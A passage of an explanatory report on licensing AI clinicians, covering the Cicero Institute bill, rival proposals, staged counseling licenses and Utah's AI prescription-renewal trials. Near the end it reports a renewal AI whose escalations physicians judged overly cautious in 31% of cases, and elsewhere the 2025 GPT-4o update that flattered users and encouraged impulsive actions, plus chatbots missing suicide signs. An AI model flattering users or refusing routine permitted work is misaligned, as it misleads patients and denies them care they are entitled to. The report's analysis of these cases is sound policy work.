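| L3 | Diagnose or treat without human review of each case |

New licenses would normally be provisional for at least two years. To convert one into a full license, a company would have to show that its system performs at least as well as a "reasonably prudent" human clinician in the same or a similar specialty. The company could apply sooner if it had clearly met the benchmarks.

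The main difference from a counselor's probationary license is that a provisional license under the bill would not necessarily require supervision. A company could hold one at level L3 and treat patients without a clinician reviewing each case. The state could require physicians to check a certain number of cases first, limit the number of patients or restrict the service to certain counties, but the bill does not require it to. Each company would need a medical director to oversee safety and quality, but that physician would not have to follow individual patients as a counselor's supervisor does.

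Limits on location or patient numbers would also have broad exceptions. With a physician's referral or attestation, a company could treat consenting patients outside those limits if they lived in an area short of health professionals, had a severe or terminal illness, or could not see a suitable clinician soon enough. These patients may have the most to gain from a new service, but they include some of the hardest cases, which a human trainee would normally take on under closer supervision. A patient cap also does little to limit harm if many patients don't count toward it. Any requirement for physicians to review cases would still apply to these patients.

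A state official would have 30 days to check that an application was complete, then 90 days to decide, with 30 more if the company's data collection needed a full ethics review. If the official missed the deadline, the company would automatically get a provisional license once it swore that it met the minimum requirements, whereas a human trainee stays unlicensed until the state acts. The provisional license would last up to 90 days while the state decided. That is a short time for a human trainee, but an AI system could treat thousands of people in 90 days, and an official too busy to decide on the application might not have set limits on the system either.

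General rules restricting AI providers would need the votes of two-thirds of a nine-member advisory board, or six members, so any four could block a rule. Four seats are for experts in fields such as AI, health technology and ethics, four are for licensed clinicians, and one is for a member of the public. The clinicians and the public member together would be one vote short of passing a restriction. The state would also have to show that the restriction addressed a real safety risk in the least restrictive way.

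The institute's reason for the two-thirds rule is that clinicians might use safety rules to keep out competitors, a risk with any board that a profession runs for itself. But requiring a simple majority on a mixed board would already prevent clinicians from outvoting everyone else. The two-thirds rule also makes it harder to add a safeguard than to grant a license, which the official can do without a board vote.

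Patients treated at L2 would get a notice that a human clinician supervises the AI and that they may ask for human review. Patients treated at L3 would have to acknowledge that there is no routine human oversight. A company with a provisional L3 license would also have to disclose that the license is provisional and warn that the law may limit some damages. A company with a provisional L2 license would not have to disclose that status, although Texas associates must put their supervisor's name on their intake forms.

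The table compares the four proposals.

| Proposal | Entry test | Supervised period | Scope | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Patel | Certification exams for clinicians | Similar to a residency | Clinical generative AI in general | FDA or a new public-private board |
| Bressman and colleagues | AI board exams for each skill | "Residency" in accredited centers | Listed functions, patients and autonomy, plus local privileges | Ideally a new federal board, with roles for the FDA and states |
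| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | Human median or better on medical licensing exams | Set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing cases | Defined tasks in one setting | New federal office, binding on states |
| Cicero Institute | State benchmarks, with no named exam | Two years provisional, but case review is optional at L3 | License class, autonomy level and validated uses | State official, with an advisory board |

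### Objections and replies

The journal that published Bressman's proposal ran a friendly but cautious editorial alongside it. In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the idea a "clever thought experiment". They argue that someone must still assess a model's specific dangers before release, so some central regulation will probably remain necessary. They also ask who would be responsible for an AI system's decisions and whether any board could develop the expertise to judge one.

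Bressman's proposal answers the point about central regulation by keeping the FDA's role before release. It also divides responsibility between developers, institutions and clinicians according to how independently the system works. The question about expertise is harder to answer, because licensing boards can judge counselors partly by drawing on their members' own experience as counselors, and no member has comparable experience of being a language model. A board with engineers, statisticians and clinicians might be able to judge one, but the four proposals leave that task to bodies that mostly don't exist yet.

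In *Should The FDA Require "Clinical Licensure" of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026), Bressman concedes there are "a lot of details to figure out" and says stronger oversight after release may be the most important part. In the same article, Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, objects to reusing human exams. He wants tests built for AI because a model may do extremely well on one test and fail badly on another. His objection applies most directly to Blumenthal and Patel's exams and to the human median in Bergman's proposal. Bressman's separate exams for each AI skill avoid part of the problem if they are designed well.

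McCoy also expects safeguards to accumulate piecemeal, some of them through malpractice suits. He warns against requiring AI to be perfect, since human clinicians make mistakes too. Most of the proposals share that concern and use human performance as the standard. But nobody has good figures for how often ordinary counselors seriously harm clients, so a state would have to measure human performance before it could say that an AI system had matched it.

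Choosing the threshold would still require judgment. Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, asked at a conference whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for software that detects sepsis. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said.

Physicians' groups object to independence at any stage. Under American Medical Association policy, AI cannot be licensed as a physician (*Who can be licensed as a physician?*). The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop". The policy doesn't fully address the Cicero proposal, which would create a separate kind of provider instead of calling an AI system a physician. Chevon Rariy, a member of an FDA advisory committee on digital health, takes a middle position. She wants human oversight to continue but told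 Craven that burnt-out clinicians cannot realistically audit every output. If so, requiring a doctor in the loop would encourage automation bias.

AFT's *Healthcare workers warn*, from a union that represents nurses and doctors as well as teachers, collects objections to the Cicero bill. Vicky Byrd, who leads the Montana Nurses Association, fears that hospitals would use AI to justify understaffing, especially in rural areas. Michael Massey, a resident physician in Maryland, doubts that anyone would be accountable when an AI system made a mistake. Massey's complaint is too strong, because the bill would require malpractice insurance and give patients the right to sue. Byrd's is harder to answer, because a staged license tests whether a system is safe for its own patients, and even a system that passed could lead a hospital to close a clinic that did more good.

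The institute replies that AI will enter health care regardless of what legislatures do, and that a license at least brings it under supervision. This is a strong argument for counseling, since millions of people already use general chatbots that no board oversees, but it would be stronger if the bill covered more of that use. The bill would not require a license for AI systems that only advise users about chronic or non-critical conditions. Suggesting a drug is often clearly distinct from prescribing it, but in counseling a suggestion such as "try writing down the thought and the evidence for it" can itself be the treatment. A company could plausibly describe a therapy chatbot for long-term depression as an adviser and avoid needing a license.

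That status could also change during a conversation. The bill classifies a condition by the information reasonably available to the system at the time, so a product might need no license to discuss poor sleep until the user mentioned a plan to die that night. A state that adopted the bill would need to decide in advance whether such a product needs a license, preferably based on the clients the product is likely to have.

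### What legislatures have done

Versions of the Cicero bill reached two legislatures in 2026. Iowa's received more attention, although Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026) reports that the institute's lobbyist was the only person who spoke in favor of it. The Iowa Independent Physician Group objected that a trained human should serve as a safety check while the technology is so new. House lawmakers advanced the bill in March, and the last step listed in BillTrack50's *IA HSB766* (2026) is an Appropriations Committee meeting on April 1.

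Idaho lawmakers introduced their bill on March 25. On March 27, members of the House Business Committee asked about human oversight, hacking and technical experts on the board, then voted to hold the bill in committee (Idaho House Business Committee, *Minutes*, 2026). Some opponents wanted less regulation. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a free-market group, marked the bill down for adding fees and requiring state approval before some AI services could enter the market.

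Neither bill passed, but the institute has kept revising its text. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that version 2.1 appeared on September 25 and still includes the two-year provisional license and the automatic license after a missed deadline. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which supplies model bills to mostly conservative state lawmakers, has posted the text as the *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft for its members to debate. According to AFT, Montana could be the next state to consider it.

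The closest bill in Congress is the Healthy Technology Act of 2025. It would let AI qualify as a prescriber under federal law if the state authorized it and the FDA approved it, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the bill in January 2025. More than a year later, it had no cosponsors and had not moved beyond its first committee, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 238*. The bill would remove one legal obstacle to AI prescribing but would not set up a federal program to train or supervise the systems.

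The federal office in Bergman's proposal would need an act of Congress too. Until then, he told Penn LDI, states should not test clinical competence and should focus on matters such as scope, supervision and enforcement. Bressman was more open to state experiments but wanted states, not developers, to set clear standards. Tanner reports that 22 states had already enacted 33 laws on AI in health care by the end of July 2026.

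*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Those states would probably have to change their laws to license AI counselors in stages.

### A staged license for counseling

None of the four proposals specifies what an AI counselor should be allowed to do first. The table below illustrates one possible sequence, which none of the groups has proposed.

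| Stage | Clients | Permitted work | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Guided exercises | Adults whom a clinician has judged stable | Sleep diaries, breathing exercises, planning the week | Clinician reads every transcript within a day |
| 2. Structured treatment | Adults with diagnosed mild or moderate depression or anxiety | An eight-week course with set topics | Clinician meets the client before and after, and reads flagged and random transcripts |
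| 3. Open-ended counseling | Adults dealing with grief, divorce or recurring depression | Choosing topics and methods with the client | Clinician is on call, follows up with clients and reads a sample |
| 4. Complex care | Teenagers, people with eating disorders or past suicide attempts | Support between sessions with a human therapist | Therapist leads treatment and reads the transcripts |
| 5. Crisis work | People in immediate danger | Assessing risk, making a safety plan, staying until help arrives | Clinician watches live and can take over |

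Supervision relaxes as a system gains experience within a stage, then tightens when the work becomes more dangerous. This follows the logic of entrustment levels. A system that is excellent at sleep diaries has not shown that it can counsel a grieving person, so it should begin that work under close supervision.

If 250 clients each had three conversations a week for eight weeks, the first stage would produce 6,000 transcripts. At five minutes each, reviewers could read them all in 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work for one clinician. If no client came to serious harm, the state could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 1.2%. Stable adults seldom come to serious harm anyway, so that result would be weak reassurance, and reviewers should also look for missed warning signs and bad advice that happened to do no damage.

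Open-ended counseling would need stronger evidence. To show that serious harm affects fewer than 1 client in 1,000, a system would need to see about 3,000 clients without seriously harming any of them. With the same amount of conversation per client, reading every transcript would take 6,000 hours. Even if reviewers read only a sample, someone should still contact every client at the end, and preferably again six months later, because transcripts don't show what happens to unhappy clients after they quit.

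A board would have to compare an AI system for crisis work directly with human crisis counselors who handle similar clients. A clean record would be the wrong test, because even good crisis counselors sometimes fail. Suppose trained people seriously mishandle 4% of such conversations and an AI system mishandles 2%. The system would be safer, but it would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 250 conversations without a serious error. The board would have to count harm from long waits for a human as well as harm from bad replies.

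The hardest part of designing staged licenses is that clients don't stay within a stage. A man who signed up for help with sleep may mention in the second week that he has been stockpiling pills. A license limits only what an AI system offers, so even a first-stage system must recognize danger, ask about it directly and stay with the client until a person responds. The state should test those skills before the system sees its first client, even though the license wouldn't allow independent crisis work until the last stage. It should also require the company to have clinicians available whenever the system is running. A company that can't afford that would have to limit the system's hours, just as a human trainee may be allowed to see clients only while a supervisor is in the building.

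## Who or what would hold the license: model, product or company

A counselor who moves from a clinic in Austin to one in El Paso keeps the same training, habits and memory. The license belongs to that one person. If the board suspends it, the person who did the harm stops seeing clients.

A state that licensed AI counselors would have to choose what the license attaches to, because an AI counselor is not a fixed unit the way a person is. One model can run inside dozens of products, one product can combine several models, and even a single conversation can jump between computer chips around the world, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* (2026). They argue that the law has to connect each action of an AI system to a human who can answer for it, and to tell AI systems apart so that a penalty falls on the right one. A human counselor's license does both because the counselor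 has only one body.

| License attaches to | What could change without a new application | Who would answer for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Instructions, reference material, safety filters, clients | The model's developer, who may never have heard of the counseling service |
| Configured product | The clinic, its clients and the staff who handle emergencies | The product's maker |
| Deployment at one site | The mix of clients, and the product itself if the vendor updates it remotely | The clinic or hospital |
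| Company | Almost anything, including the model | The company and its named officers |

### The base model

Bressman and colleagues would license the base model, meaning the underlying language model before another company adds its own instructions and tools. This would avoid repeated testing, since one set of exams would serve every product built on the model.

Much of a system's behavior depends on what the product's maker adds to the model. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbot models in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers. Half of the test conditions added an instruction that gave the user's age and told the model to focus on safety and discourage emotional dependence. The models failed 43.3% of the applicable safety criteria without the instruction and 24.9% with it. A license for the base model would cover its use with or without such an instruction.

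The instruction reduced failures involving emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but the models still missed or mishandled indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. Although a better instruction might have helped more, the result suggests that some faults come from the model and others from the product, so a state should probably test both.

Daniel Epstein, an Australian general practitioner, has proposed treating the model as an "ingredient" of the product. Australia already limits some medicines to ingredients on a permitted list, but a permitted ingredient doesn't make a medicine safe, and a regulator would still have to evaluate the finished product. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on Australian rules on matters such as vaccines and drug subsidies, and found that supplying the relevant rule with the question changed a model's score by up to 36 percentage points.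 Clinics would also need to know which model a product uses, and in Epstein's experience vendors rarely tell them.

### The product and the place where it runs

A license for the configured product would cover the model, its instructions, its reference material and its safety filters together. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes a similar unit, a "clinical AI skill", which also specifies the intended patients and when a human must review the output. A change to any part would create a new version.

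The therapy app Ash shows why a product's parts need testing together. It combines a conversational model with a separate program that screens for signs of suicide risk and self-harm. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 20,000 real conversations. Clinicians confirmed 80 in which the separate program had missed such signs, but the conversational model had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. Most of the researchers work for Ash's maker. Still, testing the detection program alone would have made the product look more dangerous than it was.

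A vendor can change a product after a clinic or charity starts offering it. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered a chatbot, Tessa, whose replies experts had written in advance. In 2022 the vendor, Cass, added generative AI, and some testers later received weight-management advice that could harm people with eating disorders. According to Michigan Public (2023), Cass's chief executive said NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA's chief executive said the charity was never told and would not have approved it. Under a product license, Cass would have needed the state's approval for the change, even if the contract allowed it.

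The same product may be safe in one clinic and dangerous in another. If a client mentions suicide at 3 a.m., one clinic may have a counselor on call and another only voicemail. Bergman wants a license for a defined scope in one setting, and told Penn LDI that "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer." The institution using the system would carry real responsibility for it. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital tool, as a warning against relying on a vendor's results. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) similarly warns against applying one hospital's thresholds for human review directly to another.

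Licensing every site separately would require a large number of clients. If 1,000 clinics each had to review 250 clients, they would need 250,000 in total, and many small clinics could not find 250 suitable people. An app that clients use at home has no site, so the closest equivalent would be the company's whole operation in a state, including its emergency staff.

### The company

The Cicero Institute's bill would give the license to a "corporate or legal entity". A state can fine a company or shut it down. The bill would require background checks on anyone who owns at least 10% of the company. A responsible official would receive legal papers and certify reports, and could serve as the medical director.

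Neither post carries the full responsibility that a counselor's supervisor has in Texas. Under the bill, the medical director would not automatically be liable for what the AI system tells patients, and being the responsible official would not by itself count as practicing a health profession. Clinicians may find this fair, since those in a survey reported in *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) assigned more liability to organizations than to individuals when an AI system acted without a clinician's review. But no individual's license would depend on how each client is treated.

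A company license could also remain valid after the company has replaced everything the state tested. The bill would partly prevent this by limiting the AI system to uses that match the validated specifications filed with the state. It would also require a record of every version for two years, so that investigators could replay a decision. However, the record need not include parts the company cannot access, such as another developer's general-purpose language model, which may be what writes the replies in a counseling app.

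Arbel and colleagues propose a more radical kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation". Humans would own it, AI systems would run it, and a digital certificate would identify each of its official acts. The threat of losing money and computing power would give the AI systems a reason to obey the law. It is far from clear that today's counseling systems would respond to that threat. An ordinary company can also already provide a human owner who answers for harm.

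The company should probably hold the license, which would cover only a named product in named settings and require the underlying model to have passed its own tests. The company could not then replace the product and keep the license, and a clinic could not blame an unknown supplier.

### One system instead of 1,000 counselors

Licensing one counselor adds one counselor to the workforce, but a company can run as many copies of a licensed AI system as its computers allow, all with the same faults.

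Suppose 1,000 counselors have 100 clients each, and each counselor has an independent 1% chance of a hidden dangerous habit, such as talking clients out of their medication. About 10 counselors will have the habit, putting about 1,000 clients at risk. The chance that more than 20 counselors have it is less than 0.2%.

Now suppose that one AI system, also with a 1% chance of the habit, serves all 100,000 clients. There is a 1% chance that all of them are at risk, and otherwise none are. The average is still 1,000 clients, so an individual client has no reason to prefer either arrangement. The state has reason to prefer the first, because other counselors and crisis lines could help 1,000 people but not 100,000. The fault might also be harder to recognize without unaffected clients for comparison.

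Researchers call this dependence on a single system "algorithmic monoculture", after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall without any sudden shock, even if it is more accurate for each member alone.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that critics have exaggerated the problem. They mostly discuss hiring, where a fixed number of jobs means the same number of applicants will miss out whichever algorithms employers use. That argument doesn't apply to counseling, because the number of clients who come to harm isn't fixed.

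The example is too favorable to human counselors in one respect, because their faults are not fully independent. In the 1980s and 1990s, many therapists used hypnosis and leading questions to "recover" memories of abuse, some of which were false. But counselors differ in training and temperament, and some rejected these methods.

Spreading clients across several AI companies would reduce the risk, but probably by less than the number of companies suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to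 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Neither study tested counseling, but a state should not assume that different products will fail independently, especially if several of them use the same model.

### How quickly a fault spreads, and how quickly a company can fix it

A counselor who holds 1,000 sessions a year and makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000 will harm about one client a year. An AI system with the same error rate that held a million conversations a day would harm about 1,000 people a day. If a licensing board took 90 days to investigate the first complaint, the system would harm about 90,000 more people before the board finished.

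A shared fault appeared in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's tests had looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company still released it.

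The same case supports the main reply to worries about copying, which is that a company can find a shared fault once and fix it everywhere. OpenAI began the release on a Thursday, recognized the problem by Sunday and changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. A board could not correct 10 bad counselors that fast, because it would first have to find each one. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about hiring, where bias may be easier to detect and remove if every decision comes from one algorithm.

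Reviewing many conversations also makes rare faults easier to find. The audit of Ash covered 20,000 conversations, which a counselor with 1,000 sessions a year would take 20 years to hold. It found three conversations about self-harm in which the app gave no crisis resources. A human counselor's supervisor would probably never see such a pattern.

If a company finds its system's fault in a tenth of the time a board needs to find a counselor's, the average exposure in the example also falls to a tenth. But this depends on someone noticing the fault. Many users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but bad advice in one of every 1,000 private conversations could continue for months. A quick repair would not help the people that advice had already harmed.

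### Caps on the number of clients

A cap on clients would limit the harm an AI system could do, as a weekly schedule does for a human trainee. In the example, a cap of 1,000 clients during the probationary license would reduce the number of people at risk in the worst case from 100,000 to 1,000.

The state could then raise the cap in steps. If 250 clients finish treatment without serious harm, the true rate is probably below about 1.2%, by the rule of three. At that rate, about six of the next 500 clients would come to serious harm. If none of those 500 do, the limit falls to 0.6%, or about six of the next 1,000. Doubling the number of clients after each stage without serious harm keeps the plausible harm at about six people per stage, while increasing it tenfold would allow about 30.

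A company that started with 250 clients and doubled every eight weeks would reach a million after 12 doublings, or just under two years. That is close to the length of the Cicero bill's provisional license. The calculation assumes that the system stays the same, that harm appears within eight weeks and that someone checks on every client, which would become expensive as the number of clients grew.

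Some of the people turned away because of caps will get no help or use a general chatbot that nobody supervises. This is the best argument for the bill's exceptions, one of which covers people in areas short of health professionals. But Stamatis and colleagues report that 137 million Americans, roughly 40% of the population, live in areas short of mental health professionals. If those areas qualified, a counseling company could find most of its clients there, and the cap would barely limit it.

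The bill's example of a cap is a maximum number of active patients, which also allows more people than it seems to. If each patient stayed for eight weeks, a cap of 1,000 active patients would allow 6,500 patients a year. A safer cap would count everyone who had started treatment.

A cap on each company's clients would not limit the number of people who depend on a shared model. If each state capped companies at 1,000 clients, ten companies using the same model in all 50 states could serve 500,000 people, and a fault in that model could affect all of them. States would have to count clients by model as well as by company, and share the totals with one another.

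## Utah's supervised trials of AI prescription renewal

Since December 2025, Utah has let an AI system renew prescriptions while physicians check its decisions, though the state has not licensed any AI system as a clinician. It has since approved trials by four more companies. The trials show how long supervised practice takes for an AI system and who checks the results, though none of them involves counseling.

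### A contract instead of a license

Each AI company works under a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that conditionally suspends specific rules for that company for a limited time. Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to negotiate these contracts and study the results. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also sign, usually the Division of Professional Licensing. The first term lasts at most 12 months and may be extended.

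Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and sells video visits with physicians, got the first contract. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is titled a draft but has signatures from October 2025. Under the agreement, the licensing division promises not to treat the AI system's renewals as unlicensed practice as long as the company follows the agreed procedures. Other laws still apply, and patients keep their right to sue.

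The contract gives weaker permission than a counselor's probationary license, since either side can end it at any time and for any reason. But it also places fewer demands on the supervising clinician. A licensed physician's name goes on every renewal, but unlike a Texas counselor's supervisor, that physician has the division's promise of no discipline merely for relying on the AI system, provided the physician has no direct contact with the patient.

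The state describes the agreement as neither a license nor an endorsement, but Eric Bressman, who co-wrote one of the proposals to license clinical AI, told the Associated Press that Utah had given something nonhuman "a medical license, whether or not we want to call it that" (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026), he calls the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook".

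Unlike a clinician seeking a license, Doctronic's AI system did not have to pass an exam before the trial. The company's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Both of the company's chief executives co-wrote the study. It also tested the treatment of new complaints, which is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis in JAMA Health Forum, found that the evidence before launch was limited and that independent evaluation was needed, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

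### From request to pharmacy

A patient who wants a renewal first proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The AI system then checks Surescripts, a national database of dispensed prescriptions, for anything more recent. If it finds a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a physician. Otherwise, it asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent health changes. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, it prepares one for 30, 60 or 90 days. Doctronic charges $4 for this, according to Medical Economics (2026).

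The AI system may not start a drug or change a dose, and a patient can get only a limited number of renewals before seeing a clinician. Its list of about 190 drugs includes treatments for common conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and asthma, as well as birth control and several antidepressants. The list excludes controlled substances and injections. The state later removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches.

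The system must escalate cases that are complex, contain conflicting information or suggest a complication. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and may send it to a Doctronic physician, so a pharmacist handles each prescription even when no physician has checked it.

### What counts as the first 250

The trial has three phases, and published accounts of them conflict. Medical Economics reported in January that physicians would check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system could work alone in that class. The signed agreement set the threshold at 250 patients in total. The state later changed the rule, so a group of drugs can now leave phase one only after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval.

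In phase two, the agreement requires physicians to check every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the system has acted. Sampling begins only in phase three, when physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases.

Requiring 250 prescriptions in each drug group is much safer than requiring 250 overall. An overall count of 250 might include 100 prescriptions for blood pressure and only two for blood thinners, which would be almost no evidence about blood thinners. The agreement sorts its drugs into classes such as cardiovascular, metabolic and mental health. With nine groups like these, counting by group would lengthen phase one from 250 prescriptions to 2,250.

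The signed agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI system, but sets no pass mark. Doctronic must also measure the share of eligible requests that the system approves. This share is useful for judging convenience, but a system could raise it by becoming less careful.

### Legion Health and the later trials

Legion Health's trial covers only maintenance drugs for psychiatric conditions, such as SSRI antidepressants. Unlike Doctronic's agreement, it has pass marks, the 98% and 99% thresholds discussed earlier, although passing the 98% threshold on the first 250 cases is weaker evidence than it may sound.

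The Utah Department of Commerce also lists "hard stops", conditions that require the system to hand the patient to a human clinician, including suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects and pregnancy. Legion may not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. Doctronic's list also includes some SSRIs, such as fluoxetine, but its agreement describes escalation triggers only in general terms. Two people taking similar antidepressants could therefore get different protection depending on which company they chose.

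In October 2026 the state announced further trials and outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Like Doctronic, August AI will renew existing prescriptions. Expect Fitness will offer assessments and exercises for physical therapy. Nolla Health's AI system may diagnose mild acne and issue a first prescription. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) calls this the first path any state has opened for AI to issue initial prescriptions. Two large local health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the state's experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

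| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe topical drugs |
| Review before sending | 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | Every prescription, by two physicians, for hundreds of cases |
| Agreement needed to advance | No number in the signed agreement | More than 98% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |
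| Review after sending | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with more than 99% agreement | Weekly reviews |
| Long-term review | 5–10% of renewals a month | Random sample each month | At least 10% of cases a month |

Nolla's threshold is probably better designed than Legion's, even though it looks lower. The 95% threshold allows for reasonable disagreement between physicians about which acne cream to try first, but a single missed hard stop keeps the system in the first phase. The state's summary of Legion's terms gives only an overall rate, under which failing to notice that a patient is suicidal would count the same as a minor disagreement about whether to renew for 60 days or 90.

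After a severe adverse event in Nolla's trial, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians must again review every case. A supervisor can likewise watch a human trainee more closely after a serious mistake.

### The first five months

Doctronic's results for its first five months, which came out in May 2026, are based on its own physicians' reviews of the AI system's decisions. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician to review a recommendation agreed 91% of the time and otherwise asked for more information. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate.

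The company has publicly cited the 97% figure as its rate of agreement with human doctors. This is generous, because the second physician saw only cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate but never lower it. If two physicians had reviewed every recommendation and were equally likely to object, both would have objected to 3% of the renewals and each alone to another 6%, leaving 85% that both approved. The same AI system could then score 97% if the state required approval from either physician, 91% if it counted only one physician's opinion, or 85% if it required approval from both.

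None of these scores would meet Legion's 98% threshold, but that doesn't show that Doctronic's system is unsafe. Under the same assumption, the two physicians would agree with each other in 88% of cases, slightly less often than either agreed with the AI system. A slide in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* similarly reports that clinicians agreed with the system about as often as with one another. These results suggest that 98% may be too strict a standard even for renewing prescriptions.

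The system declined to recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases. Physicians thought 31% of its clinical escalations were overly cautious. At these rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommended renewals, about 22 of which neither physician would approve, and as many as 87 unnecessary referrals. A careful system should make more unnecessary referrals than bad renewals, because an unnecessary referral usually takes some of the patient's time, while a bad renewal could cause bleeding or a fall.

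Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. The state says its agreements give companies no incentive to escalate fewer requests to physicians. But Doctronic offers a free video visit to patients whose requests the system doesn't approve, so each additional approval could save the company a physician's time. If Doctronic makes the system more permissive, results from the earlier, more cautious version won't show how often the new one wrongly approves renewals.

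A bigger limitation is that the physicians judged each renewal using the information the AI system had gathered. If the system did not ask about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, a physician reading its notes might approve a blood thinner, unaware of the problem, and the case would count as agreement. To find such errors, someone would have to interview some of the patients again without seeing the AI system's notes.

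### Fewer than 600 renewals

Later figures show that little of this practice had taken place. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes company data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published on October 22. Patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI system completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter, compared with 72% in the earlier results. The two percentages probably measure different things. A person who fails the identity check or asks for a drug that isn't on the list has still made a request, but the system may never make a recommendation.

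In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both physicians disagreed with the AI system and raised safety concerns. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, they made up just over 2% of that total. Doctronic says that no patient was harmed. That is encouraging, but physicians could stop a bad renewal during phase one, so their review deserves as much credit as the AI system.

The trial was still in phase one in July 2026, with physicians checking every renewal. At fewer than 67 completed renewals a month, nine drug groups would need nearly three years to reach 250 each, even if patients were spread evenly among them. Blood pressure drugs would get there much sooner, and some less common drugs might never reach 250. The signed agreement allows 12 months, plus one extension of up to 12 more. A state that wants evidence on each group may have to recruit more patients, license the AI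 only for the groups that reach 250, or allow more time.

The first term ended in late October. The state describes any continuation as a new decision, not an automatic renewal. In mid-November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available, which suggests that the state extended the trial.

The independent review was not out by then. Ten volunteer clinicians were checking Doctronic's figures for the state, although the AI policy office says in its FAQ that it verifies the key numbers companies report. Volunteers may do this well, but if the state planned to rely on the results, it could have hired reviewers before the first patient enrolled. Those reviewers could have judged each case as it arrived, without knowing what Doctronic's physicians had decided.

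After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported no robust evidence of benefits, because the state had left most of those measurements for later phases. The state had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages. An outside security test found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit, but the state thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

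### The medical board asks for a halt

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned about the trial from news reports in January, after the system was live and about three months after the state had signed the agreement. On April 20, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the program immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a refill is a medical decision because each one requires someone to consider side effects, new drug interactions and whether the dose is still right. Without that review, it argued, a patient may spend months or years on a treatment that no longer suits them.

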